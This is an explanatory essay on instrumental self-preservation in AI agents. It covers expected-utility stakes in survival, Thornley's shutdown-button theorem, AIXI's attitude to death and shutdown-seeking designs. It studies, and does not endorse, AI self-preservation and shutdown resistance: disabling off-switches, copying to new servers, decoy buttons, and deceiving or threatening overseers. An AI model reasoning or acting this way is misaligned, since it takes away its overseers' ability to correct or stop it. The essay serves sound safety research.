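# When AI systems have reason to spend resources on their own survival

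## The question and its basic terms

Instrumental self-preservation is the idea that an AI system may have a reason to keep itself running, even if nobody gave it survival as a goal, because it can't pursue its other goals after it is shut down. The idea is part of a wider debate about whether people will be able to correct or stop advanced AI systems. It concerns *agents*, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes roughly as systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that do whatever they believe will best achieve those goals. Tarsney notes that a language model on its own is not much of an agent by this standard. It comes closer when it runs inside software that gives it an objective, lets it make a plan and then carries out the plan.

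The question arises for some AI systems but not others. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) contrasts MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, with an imagined machine called Robot. MuZero acts as if it knows that a rook is worth more than a knight and wants to checkmate its opponent. But it does not know that people could switch it off, and it could not prevent them, so whether it shuts down depends almost entirely on what people want. Robot also has a goal, but it knows about its off-switch and can perhaps disable it. Other machines of this kind might make promises or threats, copy themselves to new servers, or block access to their power source, so whether they shut down depends partly on their own goals.

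Readers who dislike saying that a machine "knows" or "wants" something can follow Thornley and take the words as shorthand for "acts as if it knows" and "acts as if it wants". The argument requires a system whose behaviour someone can predict by asking what would serve its goal, but the system need not have feelings or fear death.

### The original argument

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the case for self-preservation with a deliberately harmless example, a robot that plays chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) sets out the reasoning. The robot values only winning as many games as possible against good players. It wins no games once unplugged, so a future in which that happens scores very low, and acts that prevent it lead to futures that score higher. The robot therefore adopts "don't let anyone unplug me" as a subgoal, although no programmer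 wrote it in. If the robot also believes that its owner will keep trying, then stopping the owner for good scores higher still, and a goal that counts only chess games gives the robot no reason not to. The same reasoning favours tougher hardware and storing backup data in several places. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the argument to a single conditional: if your goal is good chess, and you play none while switched off, then you should try to stay on.

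Omohundro called such subgoals "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. The word can mislead because, as Bostrom (2012) points out in *The Superintelligent Will*, it suggests an inner urge of the kind people feel. He and Omohundro mean something closer to filing a tax return, which most people do without feeling any urge to, because trouble with the tax office would interfere with nearly everything else they care about.

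Bostrom's version starts from the distinction between final and instrumental goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with a final one. For a robot that fetches coffee, getting coffee to the desk is a final goal, and keeping its battery charged is an instrumental one. Some instrumental goals are *convergent*, meaning that attaining them "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence, and survival is one of his examples of a convergent goal. If an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, then in many scenarios the agent can make success more likely by acting later, so it has a reason now to try to survive.

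The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the argument its best-known form in 2019, in a line that Thornley quotes: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An article in Scientific American also uses the example of a coffee-fetching robot. According to the article, the robot has a goal of continuing to exist because it cannot achieve its purpose if it is dead, and this goal is neither innate nor something people gave it.

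These versions differ in strength. Omohundro claims that a chess robot *will* fight its owner, while Bostrom claims only that agents with no intrinsic concern for survival would "under a fairly wide range of conditions" care about it instrumentally "to some degree". Even the weaker claim requires that the agent's goal extend into the future and that the agent's presence make a difference to achieving it. The premise that survival would help also doesn't by itself establish that agents will avoid shutdown, and critics such as Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, hold that this conclusion requires further assumptions about what else the agents value.

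### Expected utility

In this literature, one act "scores higher" than another if its expected utility is greater. A utility function assigns a number to every possible result, with higher numbers for results the agent prefers. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by the probability that the act leads to that result. An expected-utility maximiser picks an act with the highest expected utility.

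Suppose the coffee robot assigns a utility of 10 to a delivered coffee and 0 to an undelivered one. It can take a short corridor, where a cleaner often switches off any robot in the way, or a longer one that avoids the cleaner. Its probability of getting through is 0.6 in the short corridor and 0.9 in the long one. The expected utility is therefore 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 for the short corridor and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 for the long one, so the robot takes the long one. It assigns no utility to staying switched on, and survival matters only because it changes the probability that the coffee is delivered. If a second robot completed the delivery whenever the first one failed, both corridors would have an expected utility of 10, and the first robot would have no reason to avoid the cleaner.

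In the talk that presented his paper, Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) gave a reason to expect real AI systems to choose like this, based on the expected utility theorem from economics. On his reading, an agent that does not behave as if it maximised expected utility is open to exploitation. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, using up time and money without getting anywhere better by their own standards. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to find and remove such flaws in themselves, as long as the repair did not take too many resources.

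That is a prediction about how machines will develop, and the theorem alone doesn't establish it. Tarsney adopts expected utility maximisation as the field's standard assumption, but he calls it a substantive one and doubts that optimisation pressure would make any sufficiently optimised agent an expected utility maximiser. The theory is most safely used to work out which acts an agent has most reason to choose, given its goal, its beliefs and the acts available to it. We have to observe a particular trained system to find out whether it chooses those acts.

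### Incentive, disposition and ability

People in this debate often conflate a system's incentive to survive, its disposition to survive, and its ability to affect whether it survives.

An *incentive* is a reason to act that comes from an agent's goals, beliefs and options, whether or not the agent acts on it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares two policies, one that keeps the system in operation and one that accepts interruption. The system's goal favours continuing if the first policy has the higher value after all the consequences, good and bad, are counted. The first policy may well not have the higher value, for example because the task is finished, another system is about to take over, or the goal itself gives weight to safety and to interruptions by the people in charge.

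A *disposition* to survive is a tendency, whatever its cause, to choose acts that keep the system running. A system can have the incentive to survive but lack the disposition, most simply because it never works out that shutdown would hurt its goal. (Bostrom thinks this failure becomes less likely as intelligence rises.) The reverse case, a disposition without the incentive, is less familiar. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a system whose user wants it to shut down. If the system confuses what is useful with what is valuable in itself, it may come to count each useful step towards shutdown as a reward. It then does best by staying on and collecting rewards for steps towards a shutdown that never comes. The paper calls this treating self-preservation as an end, though one could object that staying on is still a means to rewards that nobody intended. Either way,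 the system tends to survive even though the user's intended goal gives it no reason to.

The difference affects what designers should do. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, an overview of the subject, stresses that the classic argument does not predict self-protection from every AI system. Chin attributes the behaviour to the combination of goal, environment and available actions, not to an inner will to exist, and concludes that designers should change that combination through the goals and information they present, the actions they permit and the supervision they provide. This is good advice when a system has an incentive to stay on, but if training has left a bare tendency to do so, removing the incentive might not change it. The behaviour alone doesn't show which case applies, and neither does the usual term for it, *shutdown resistance*, which covers anything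 a system does that prevents or delays a shutdown, whatever the motive.

*Ability* is a matter of degree. Thornley models it with a shutdown button and an agent that has three options: leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to cause them to press it. In his basic set-up, the options differ only in how likely they make it that the button is pressed. An agent that can lower that probability from 80 per cent to 79 has only a little ability to protect itself, while one that can lower it to 5 per cent has a great deal.

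The probabilities in Thornley's model are the agent's own estimates, so they determine what it has an incentive to do, not whether it would succeed. An agent that wrongly believes it can stop a shutdown by deleting a certain file has an incentive to delete the file, even though doing so would not prevent the shutdown. Another agent may have a password that would let it cancel the shutdown, but if it doesn't know what the password is for, it has no reason to use it.

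### What survival means for software

"Survival" has more or less one meaning for a chess robot in a single metal body, but it can mean several things for a language model. A language model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, which a computer loads in order to run it. Many computers can run the same file at once. A developer can stop all of these running processes while keeping the file, or train a new version and delete the old one. Whether the system survives each of these events depends on whether "the system" means the running processes, the file, or the series of versions.

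*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five things that a model's "I" might refer to, each with its own condition for ending. The right-hand column below applies these conditions to an event in which an operator stops a process and deletes every copy of its weights, while a different model from the same series keeps pursuing the same objective.

| What "I" refers to | When it ends | After the event |
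|---|---|---|
| The running process | When the process ends, even if someone replays its context | Ended |
| The weights | When that exact set of numbers no longer exists anywhere | Ended |
| The model family | When the lineage has no members left | Continues |
| The goal | When no system pursues that objective | Continues |
| The preferences | When nothing has those preferences any more | Depends on the other model |

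Hao and Ho also tested whether the choice of referent affects what models say they would accept. They fine-tuned five openly available models on plain statements of identity, such as "you are your weight file", after filtering out anything that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment. Then they presented a scenario in which a maintainer shuts down the current deployment, deletes its parameters and hands the work to an identical deployment elsewhere. Models trained to identify with their goal approved in 95 per cent of responses, against 47 per cent for the untrained models. Models trained to identify with their weights approved in 74 per cent, but in only 18 per cent when the replacement was an unrelated system. These results are multiple-choice answers about hypothetical scenarios, from models that the researchers had trained to identify with a particular thing. They are evidence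 that a self-description can shape a stated attitude to deletion, but they don't show which self-description an ordinary model has, or what it would do with access to its own off-switch.

An agent that cares only about its goal doesn't need to decide whether a copy would be *itself*. It needs to forecast how well the goal will be achieved under each arrangement. If the goal is to find a proof of some theorem, and an identical copy will carry on the search just as well, losing one process does little harm to the goal. Stored weights are also useful, but only in proportion to the chance that somebody loads them again in time, because they can't continue the search until then. If the goal refers to a particular machine (say, that *this* robot should win the tournament), a copy can't substitute for it.

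Bostrom points out that software agents can switch bodies and make exact duplicates of themselves, so keeping a particular implementation going need not matter much to them. For such agents, he writes, "goal-continuity might be said to constitute a key aspect of survival". A system can therefore lose what matters to it while its process keeps running. Omohundro's chess robot resists an owner who wants it to value checkers as well, because the altered robot would play less chess. But a system may accept a change that preserves some of its original goals if the alternative is destruction.

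An AI system that has copies or successors still has some reason to protect itself. Omohundro expects systems to spread copies of themselves, or agents that act for them, over many locations, so that losing any one is less serious. But he adds that each will usually still want to preserve itself, because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's. It has little reason to doubt the commitment of an exact duplicate, but much more reason to doubt that of a newly trained model that its developers merely describe as having the same goal. For an agent of this kind, then, survival means continuing to operate in a form that can still act on its present goals, and other systems are more or less reliable substitutes.

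The strength of an agent's reason to spend resources on its own survival depends on two abilities. The first is the ability to change outcomes by continuing to run, beyond what would happen without it. The second is the ability to change its own chance of continuing to run. MuZero could win more games if it kept running, but it can't affect whether it does. A robot that has delivered its last coffee may be able to disable its off-switch, but would gain nothing by doing so. A robot that still has deliveries to make, has no replacement and can disable its off-switch has both abilities. Whether protecting itself is worthwhile then depends on how many resources that would take.

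## What continued operation is worth to a rational agent

An agent deciding whether to protect itself compares its expected utility if it keeps running, V_on, with its expected utility if it stops, V_off. The difference, V_on − V_off, is the agent's *stake in survival*, which measures how much worse its goal will fare if it stops. V_off is often well above zero, because the agent's finished work keeps its value and people or other machines may carry on with the rest.

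### When protection pays

Suppose the agent will survive with probability p if it does nothing. Its expected utility is then p × V_on + (1 − p) × V_off. Suppose also that some act would raise the probability of survival to q, at a cost of c in the same units of utility. With the act, the agent's expected utility is q × V_on + (1 − q) × V_off − c. Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves (q − p) × (V_on − V_off) − c, and the act is rational when this is greater than zero. In other words, protection pays when

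(rise in survival probability) × (V_on − V_off) > cost.

The rise in survival probability is the act's *protective effect*, and the whole left-hand side is the gain from protection.

Let V_on be 10 and V_off be 4, and let the act raise the probability of survival from 0.7 to 0.9 but use resources worth 1. Without the act, the agent expects 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. With it, the agent expects 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, before subtracting the resources used. The gain is 1.2, so the act is worthwhile by 0.2. Now suppose the danger and the means of protection stay the same, but another system would do most of the work if this one stopped, so V_off is 6. The gain falls to 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, which is less than the resources used, and the agent should not take the act. If no available act changes the probability of survival, the gain is zero however much V_on exceeds V_off, and any resources spent on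 protection are wasted.

The rule assumes that the act uses a fixed amount of resources and changes only the odds of survival. Some real acts would have other effects. A robot that locks its owners out of the control room may survive, but its owners may then stop giving it work, which lowers V_on. In such cases the agent has to compare courses of action with all their consequences, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* does. The rule also covers only a single act, and an agent with several kinds of protection available has to decide both which to choose and how much of its resources to use.

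### Valuable to have, rational to pursue

Survival can be valuable to an agent that has no way to preserve itself. The life of a prisoner who is awaiting execution and cannot escape can matter to him as much as anyone's does. His stake is large, but his protective effect is zero, so under the rule an attempt to protect himself has no value, even though his life does. His ability to protect himself determines whether the value of his life can guide any choice about saving it. If a guard forgets to lock the door, the prisoner gains a reason to walk out, although his life matters to him no more than before.

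An agent that can't save itself may still have useful things to do before it is shut down. A condemned prisoner can write to his children, and an AI system that expects to be shut down tomorrow can leave clear notes for its successor. Such acts raise V_off, the value the agent expects if it is shut down, and so make its goal less dependent on its survival. They are worth more when shutdown is more likely.

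An agent with a large stake in its survival also won't necessarily protect itself. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow divides Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence into the claim that certain things would be valuable for an agent to have and the claim that it would be rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take, and he might fail anyway. He warns that people slide from one claim to the other when they say that an AI system "will be incentivised" to do something. Any positive stake makes survival valuable, but protecting itself is rational only if the agent can take an action that improves its odds of survival enough to justify the resources it takes.

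Some people have answered Gallow that a superintelligent system could get resources and protection so easily that it would pursue nearly everything useful. He replies that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so a claim about the drawbacks it faces is partly a claim about its desires. If its only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, every detour is a drawback, however intelligent it is. His reply holds up fairly well even when the drawback is lost time. A faster system needs fewer seconds to disable an off-switch, but it could also do more of its task in each of those seconds, so it doesn't necessarily give up less progress toward its goal.

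### Survival as a final goal

So far the agent has wanted survival only for what it can do while running. An agent could also want survival for its own sake, which would add to its stake and give it a reason to survive even if a successor could do the work just as well. Suppose there is such a successor, so that V_on and V_off are both 10 when only the work counts. An agent that cares only about the work has a stake of zero. If it also assigns a utility of 6 to its own continued existence, V_on rises to 16, the stake is 6, and the agent will give up as much as 1.2 in utility for the same improvement in its odds as before.

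Some decision theories give survival much more weight than that. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) describes Roy's safety-first criterion of 1952, under which an investor picks the portfolio with the lowest probability of falling below a disaster threshold. It also describes extensions of expected utility theory in which some outcomes have infinite weight, or are compared first, with other outcomes used only to break ties. An agent that ranked its own survival this way would give up any finite amount of anything else for the smallest improvement in its chances. These theories assume that survival has priority, whereas Omohundro and Bostrom try to derive it from other goals.

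The classic argument for self-preservation does not assume that an agent values survival for its own sake. As *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) points out, the argument applies even to a robot that is otherwise indifferent between life and death. The rest of this section concerns such agents, except where noted.

### The option to stop later

So far V_on has been a single number, but an agent that keeps running will usually face further choices, which may include stopping. *The Veto Variable* (2026) bases its case against accepting shutdown on "optionality", which means being in a state from which more future goals remain attainable. It argues that any agent with an unachieved goal has reason to avoid states that make the goal unattainable, including shutdown. But an agent with one goal gains nothing from being able to achieve others. The argument is clearer when stated for a single goal, and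 economists have a standard way of doing that.

*Dynamic Programming* (2024) describes an optimal stopping problem in which a decision maker observes the current state in each period and decides whether to continue or stop. Stopping brings a final reward and ends the process. The book's example is a financial option that lets its holder buy an asset at a fixed price, either today or on any future date, but only once.

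Suppose an agent's goal will score 4 if the agent stops, whether today or tomorrow. If the agent keeps running permanently, the score will be either 10 or −6, with equal probability, and the agent will learn tomorrow which. If it had to choose today between stopping and running permanently, it should stop, because running permanently has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2. But if it can decide tomorrow, it will keep running if it learns the score would be 10 and stop otherwise. Waiting therefore has an expected score of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, so the agent should keep running today.

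An agent that keeps running can still plan to stop at the next opportunity, whatever happens in the meantime. If it loses nothing by waiting and stopping will be worth as much then as it is now, this plan is exactly as good as stopping now. An agent that trusts its later choices will expect to depart from the plan only for something at least as good, so continuing is never worse than stopping now. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states the principle more generally: extra options can't lower the best expected value an agent can attain, as long as the old options keep their value and the agent gives up nothing extra to keep them available. It adds that extra options may not raise the best value either, and that a trained system may use its options poorly.

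"Never worse" is a weak conclusion. An agent that is certain to stop tomorrow whatever it learns gains nothing from being able to wait, so it shouldn't spend any resources to keep that option. The argument also relies on the agent being able to stop itself but not restart itself afterward. If people would reliably restart it whenever it was needed, stopping today would rule out very few of its later options.

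The argument fails most obviously when running the agent uses too many resources. In the example, waiting was worth 3 more than stopping, so if using a day's electricity and computing time would set the goal back by more than 3, the agent should stop at once. Having more choices can also be a disadvantage. Gallow mentions the effort of deliberating over a longer menu and the resentment of others whose menus are shorter, and he thinks it can be perfectly rational to prefer a curated list.

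The argument also fails if the agent can't trust its later choices. Suppose engineers will retrain the agent overnight, and the new version won't mind the outcome that scores −6. The new version will keep running whatever the news, so waiting is worth only 2 by the agent's present standards, and stopping today is better. Trust can break down even when the goal stays the same, as in a case that Gallow builds from a well-known puzzle about prediction. An agent wants only paperclips. Experimenters have analysed its program, and their predictions are never wrong. They gave it 100 paperclips in advance if they predicted that it would later hand one back, and none otherwise. The agent chooses whichever act would be the best news about what it has. If it doesn't know the prediction, it will hand one back, because that is a sign that it received 100. If it does know, handing one back is just a loss,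 so it will refuse, and the experimenters will have predicted that and given it nothing. Before any of this happens, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant of the prediction. Under the orthodox theory of such sequences of choices, it does so, because it expects to gain 9 paperclips overall instead of 0. If it could trust its later self to follow the original plan, it would keep the 90 and gain 99.

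Finally, the harm may come before the agent has another chance to stop. A delivery robot whose battery may catch fire tonight can't avoid the fire by planning to stop tomorrow. If a fire has a one in ten chance of happening and would set the robot's goal back by 50, the value of waiting drops from 7 to 2.

Keeping options open also differs from staying alive. Gallow imagines a game in which an agent can either take a safe option, which guarantees its survival but ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives the round, it gets the same choice again. Roulette can therefore lead to more choices, so an agent that valued future choices for their own sake could have a reason to take a risk that an agent concerned with survival would refuse.

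### When the stake is zero or negative

An agent's stake in continuing to operate is zero when its goal will be achieved equally well without it. This includes cases where the task is finished, an equally good replacement is available, or the goal concerns something the agent can't influence. The agent then has no reason to spend resources on either preventing its shutdown or bringing it about.

The stake is negative when the goal would be better served without the agent. This can happen if a fault makes the agent spoil its own work, or if its operation uses up something the goal requires it to save. A more ordinary case is a better successor that can start only when the old system stops. If V_on is 10 and V_off is 12, the stake is −2. Raising the probability of survival from 0.7 to 0.9 would then lower the expected value by 0.4, even if doing so used no resources. Lowering it from 0.7 to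 0.2 would raise the expected value by 0.5 × 2 = 1, so a rational agent would spend up to 1 to make its own shutdown that much more likely. A request to shut down can also reduce the stake, if the agent takes it as evidence that its operation is doing harm.

A stake of exactly zero is hard to maintain, because any small improvement to one of the two futures makes the agent prefer it. Thornley proves a theorem about this and illustrates it with an agent that can have a short or long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. To be useful, the agent should prefer more facts to fewer in lives of the same length. There are 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can compare every pair, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of them, so in at least 30 it prefers either the short life or the long one. For example, if it is indifferent between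 a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 3 facts, it must prefer a long life with 4 facts to a short one with 3.

The result doesn't favour survival in particular, since the agent could prefer either to survive or not to. It also assumes that the agent can compare every pair of lives. An agent with gaps in its preferences could lack a preference in many more cases, and Thornley has explored training agents to have such gaps.

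### Thornley's theorem on the shutdown button

The rule for when protection is worthwhile requires numerical utilities. Thornley's main theorem gives a similar result for agents that merely prefer some prospects to others. It uses his model of the shutdown button, in which the agent can leave the button alone (Leave), try to prevent a press (Prevent) or try to bring one about. Thornley calls the last act Cause, and Thorstad, who restates the theorem, calls it Press. None of the three acts uses any resources or affects anything except the odds of a press.

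The theorem applies to any agent that meets six conditions:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It thinks at least one step ahead, predicting what would follow each act and judging the act by that prediction.
- It cares about what follows from an attempt to manipulate the button but not about the attempt itself.
- It doesn't mind how probability is divided among prospects between which it is indifferent.
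- Its preferences are transitive, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers A to B if and only if it also prefers a higher chance of A, with B as the alternative, to a lower one.

An agent of this kind will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the prospect of continued operation to the prospect of shutdown, and Press if it has the opposite preference.

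The reason is roughly that running on after choosing Prevent is just like running on after choosing Leave, except that the agent has tried to interfere with the button, and by the third condition it doesn't care about that. The same goes for shutdown. To the agent, then, the acts differ only in the odds, and by the last condition it wants the best odds of whichever prospect it prefers. The theorem assumes that the agent gives up nothing by choosing Prevent, so an agent that prefers to keep running will choose it, however slight the preference and however little Prevent improves its odds. Thornley drops that assumption in a further theorem, which concerns what a patient agent would give up to influence the button.

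Thorstad grants five of the conditions for the sake of argument and concentrates on the third, that the agent is indifferent to its own interference. In his example, a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk would rather eat it than not, but would rather drop it once its owner says to. An AI system might likewise prefer to keep running when nobody has asked it to stop, but prefer to comply once somebody has. An agent that respects people's wishes will care whether it obeys a request or frustrates it, even if everything that follows is the same. Such an agent fails the third condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

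Thornley anticipates such an objection and doubts that training can reliably instil the right aversion. Suppose developers penalise an agent for blocking people's path to the button until it stops. It may have learned to leave the button alone in general, or only not to block people's path. In the second case, it might still build a decoy button, talk people out of pressing the real one, or get another agent to block their path. The aversion might also be too weak, so that it holds in training but fails when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. Thorstad replies that developers need to train this particular aversion only if the agent lacks a more general regard for what people want, and that Thornley hasn't shown that it would lack this. Thornley and Thorstad disagree about whether the agents people actually build will be indifferent to interfering with the button,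 which the proof doesn't establish, though neither disputes the proof itself.

### When the reward scale decides

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. Its attitude to death depends on what looks like a bookkeeping choice. At each step, AIXI acts and then receives an observation and a numerical reward, and it tries to maximize the expected total of its future rewards. It can learn any environment that a computer program could describe. Nobody could build it, because no computer could carry out its calculations in full, but it is useful for studying what very capable reward-seeking agents might do.

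The paper defines death as the end of this exchange, after which the agent observes nothing and takes no actions. AIXI's model of the world can represent death because the probabilities it assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9 after a certain act, Martin and colleagues interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of the probability that the act will kill it. They prove that an agent with such a model values every course of action exactly as it would if death were a state that it could never leave and in which its reward was always 0. This 0 doesn't have to be programmed in, because missing observations add nothing to the total reward the agent expects.

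They then prove two results about AIμ, a version of the agent that already knows how its environment works. If all rewards are zero or more, AIμ avoids any act that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an act whenever one is available. Both results follow from the fact that a certainly fatal act has a value of 0. When rewards can't be negative, some other act has a value above 0 (the paper sets aside situations in which every act is worth 0), so the fatal act is not the best one. When all rewards are negative, every act that might leave the agent alive has a value below 0, so the fatal act is the best one.

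This is surprising because raising or lowering every reward by the same amount normally doesn't change an agent's choice, since the differences between results stay the same. But here the value of death stays at 0 when the rewards shift. The table shows an agent that can either die at once or keep doing a job with an average reward of 0.3 per step.

| | Original rewards | Every reward lowered by 1, death included | Every reward lowered by 1, death fixed at 0 |
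|---|---|---|---|
| Value of running on | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Value of death | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Stake in survival | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Better choice | Run on | Run on | Die |

Lowering the rewards reduces V_on but leaves V_off unchanged, so the stake changes sign. The same problem can arise in much simpler systems if the score stops accumulating when the agent stops running. If a designer replaces a reward for each good step with a penalty for each bad one, an agent that can end the task early now has a reason to do so, though the designer may think that only the scale has changed. Designers can avoid the problem by giving death an explicit reward and adjusting it whenever they adjust the others.

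These two results don't directly apply to an agent that has to learn about its environment, because such an agent misjudges the danger it faces. Each time it survives a risk, it gains evidence that there was no risk, and it can never observe the contrary evidence, which would be its own death. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of death, along the course it actually takes, falls towards zero however dangerous the environment is. An agent that sees no danger also expects protection to have no effect, so it has no reason to spend resources on protection even if its stake in survival is large. It may still believe that an action it has never taken, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

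Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using the reward scale as a safety device. An agent with negative rewards would destroy itself once it became competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself further. They acknowledge that a suicidal agent would pose its own dangers, and that it would be hard to design a reasonably safe way for it to destroy itself.

### AI systems that seek shutdown

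In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop a similar idea into a full proposal to build AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They claim that developers could potentially implement this goal through reinforcement learning, that it would avoid some of the dangerous effects of instrumental convergence, and that it would create tripwires that reveal dangerous capabilities. The second benefit follows from the sign of the stake. For such a system, V_off is greater than V_on, so any act whose only effect is to keep it running would leave it worse off.

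*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) notes that an agent whose goal is to be shut down is fairly safe but not very useful, because it will shut itself down instead of doing its tasks. In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) describes two ways around this. The developers can make shutdown hard to achieve and give the system a secondary objective to pursue if it fails. Or they can give it no other goal but promise to shut it down once it has done a reasonable job on some task. The first design acts as a tripwire, because a system much more powerful than its developers realised will reach its off-switch and turn itself off, while one of the expected ability can't reach the switch and will work on the secondary objective.

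A more serious objection is that such a system might use harmful means to get itself shut down. Thornley's theorem implies that an agent that prefers shutdown and meets the six conditions will choose Press, so it has a reason to influence the people who control the button. If they won't press it willingly, the agent might deceive them, or do something alarming enough that they feel they have to. Conitzer worries about more extreme cases, such as a system that blows up the world to stop itself, or one that first creates other powerful AI systems to make sure it has really been shut down. Those other systems might not want to be shut down themselves.

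Goldstein and Robinson argue that their proposal can overcome the problem of manipulation. Conitzer's second design suggests one way to reduce it. If the system believes that honest work will lead to shutdown, it has less to gain from threats. But the system has to trust its developers to keep their promise. Honest work also has to remain the easiest route to shutdown that the system can find, and a very capable system may be able to frighten people into shutting it down sooner than it could finish the job.

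## How much an agent should spend on protecting itself

The rule for a single protective act determines whether an agent should take a particular precaution. But an agent can spend more or less on most precautions, so it also has to decide how much to spend. Resources it uses for protection can't also go toward its goal. For example, a delivery robot that spends all day checking its wiring makes no deliveries. In many cases, the best amount to spend on protection is small or zero.

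### A small model of the budget

The following model is an illustration made for this purpose, not a result from the literature, and its numbers describe no real system. An agent has one unit of resources, such as a day of computing time. It spends a share x on protection and produces 1 − x if it survives. If it doesn't survive, its unspent resources go to waste, and people or other machines produce w without it. When w is 0.8, for instance, a replacement would achieve 80 per cent of what the agent could have achieved by putting everything into the goal. The agent's chance of survival is

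p(x) = 1 − (1 − p0)e^(−kx).

Here p0 is its chance without any protection, and k measures how well protection works. Each further bit of spending removes the same fraction of whatever risk remains. If k is 20, spending 1 per cent of the budget removes about 18 per cent of the risk, and the next 1 per cent removes about 18 per cent of the rest. The agent's expected output is

p(x)(1 − x) + (1 − p(x))w.

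To see whether it should spend anything at all, take a very small first amount, d. Spending d raises the chance of survival by about k(1 − p0)d. Survival is worth 1 − w more than being stopped, so the gain is k(1 − p0)(1 − w)d. The agent also gives up d of output, but only if it survives to produce it, which has probability p0. The expected loss is therefore p0 × d, and the gain is larger when

k > p0 / ((1 − p0)(1 − w)).

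Below this threshold, the agent should spend nothing. Larger amounts don't help either, because each further bit of spending removes less risk than the one before and leaves less output to protect. Above the threshold, the agent should spend until the loss from spending a little more equals the gain, which happens when (1 − p0)e^(−kx)(1 + k(1 − x − w)) = 1.

| The agent's situation | p0 | w | k | Threshold for k | Best share for protection |
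|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would do the work | 0.9 | 0 | 20 | 9 | 3.5% |
| A replacement would do most of it | 0.9 | 0.8 | 20 | 45 | 0 |
| No replacement, more danger | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 1 | 11.2% |
| No replacement, very little danger | 0.99 | 0 | 20 | 99 | 0 |
| No replacement, much better protection | 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 9 | 2.3% |

In the top row, protection raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to about 0.95 and expected output from 0.900 to about 0.917. Output therefore improves by just under 2 per cent for an agent that nobody can replace and whose protection works well. If a replacement would do 80 per cent of the work, the same agent should spend nothing on protection. If w were 0.99, the threshold would be 900, and as w approaches 1, no protection is worthwhile, however effective.

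In the bottom row, the agent has better protection but spends less on it. With p0 at 0.9 and no replacement, the best share is zero until k passes 9, peaks at about 3.7 per cent when k is around 26, and then declines. At k = 1,000 it is under half a per cent, although the agent then survives with a probability of about 0.999. An agent with very good protection needs to spend little on it, so low spending is poor evidence that an agent has little interest in surviving.

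The threshold depends on the assumption that even the first bit of spending gives some protection. Peter (2025), in *The Self-Protection Problem*, a survey of the technical side of the subject, warns that even in the simplest models the benefit need not level off smoothly as spending rises. Suppose the only protection available is a backup power supply that uses 0.04 of the budget and raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.99, and that half a power supply is useless. A small amount of spending then brings no benefit, but buying the whole supply would raise the expected output of an agent without a replacement from 0.9 to 0.96 × 0.99 ≈ 0.95. When protection is only available in fixed amounts like this, the agent has to apply the rule for single acts to each purchase.

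### What the economics of insurance adds

In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, the economists Ehrlich and Becker (1972) distinguished *self-protection*, which makes a loss less likely, from *self-insurance*, which makes it smaller. A burglar alarm is self-protection, while a safe is self-insurance because it limits what a burglar can take. In the budget model, the share x goes to self-protection. An AI system insures itself when it saves its results, writes notes for a successor or arranges for a copy to take over, because each of these raises w.

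Insurance and self-protection can compete. In a passage that the blog Healthcare Economist quotes, Ehrlich and Becker argue that market insurance would usually discourage self-protection, because its main effect is to "narrow the differences between incomes in different states". The same thing happens in the model, where raising w from 0 to 0.8 raises the threshold from 9 to 45. Insured homeowners still have a reason to stay careful if the insurer can see their alarm and lowers their premium for having it. An AI system that relies on a successor pays no premium, so it has no such reason.

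A more cautious agent may not spend more on self-protection. Ehrlich and Becker suspected that people who enjoy risk could have as strong a reason to protect themselves as people who avoid it. Protection can fail, and somebody who buys an alarm and is burgled anyway ends up worse off than somebody who is burgled without having bought one. A person who mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome may therefore prefer to keep the money. The budget model avoids this complication by counting every unit of output equally.

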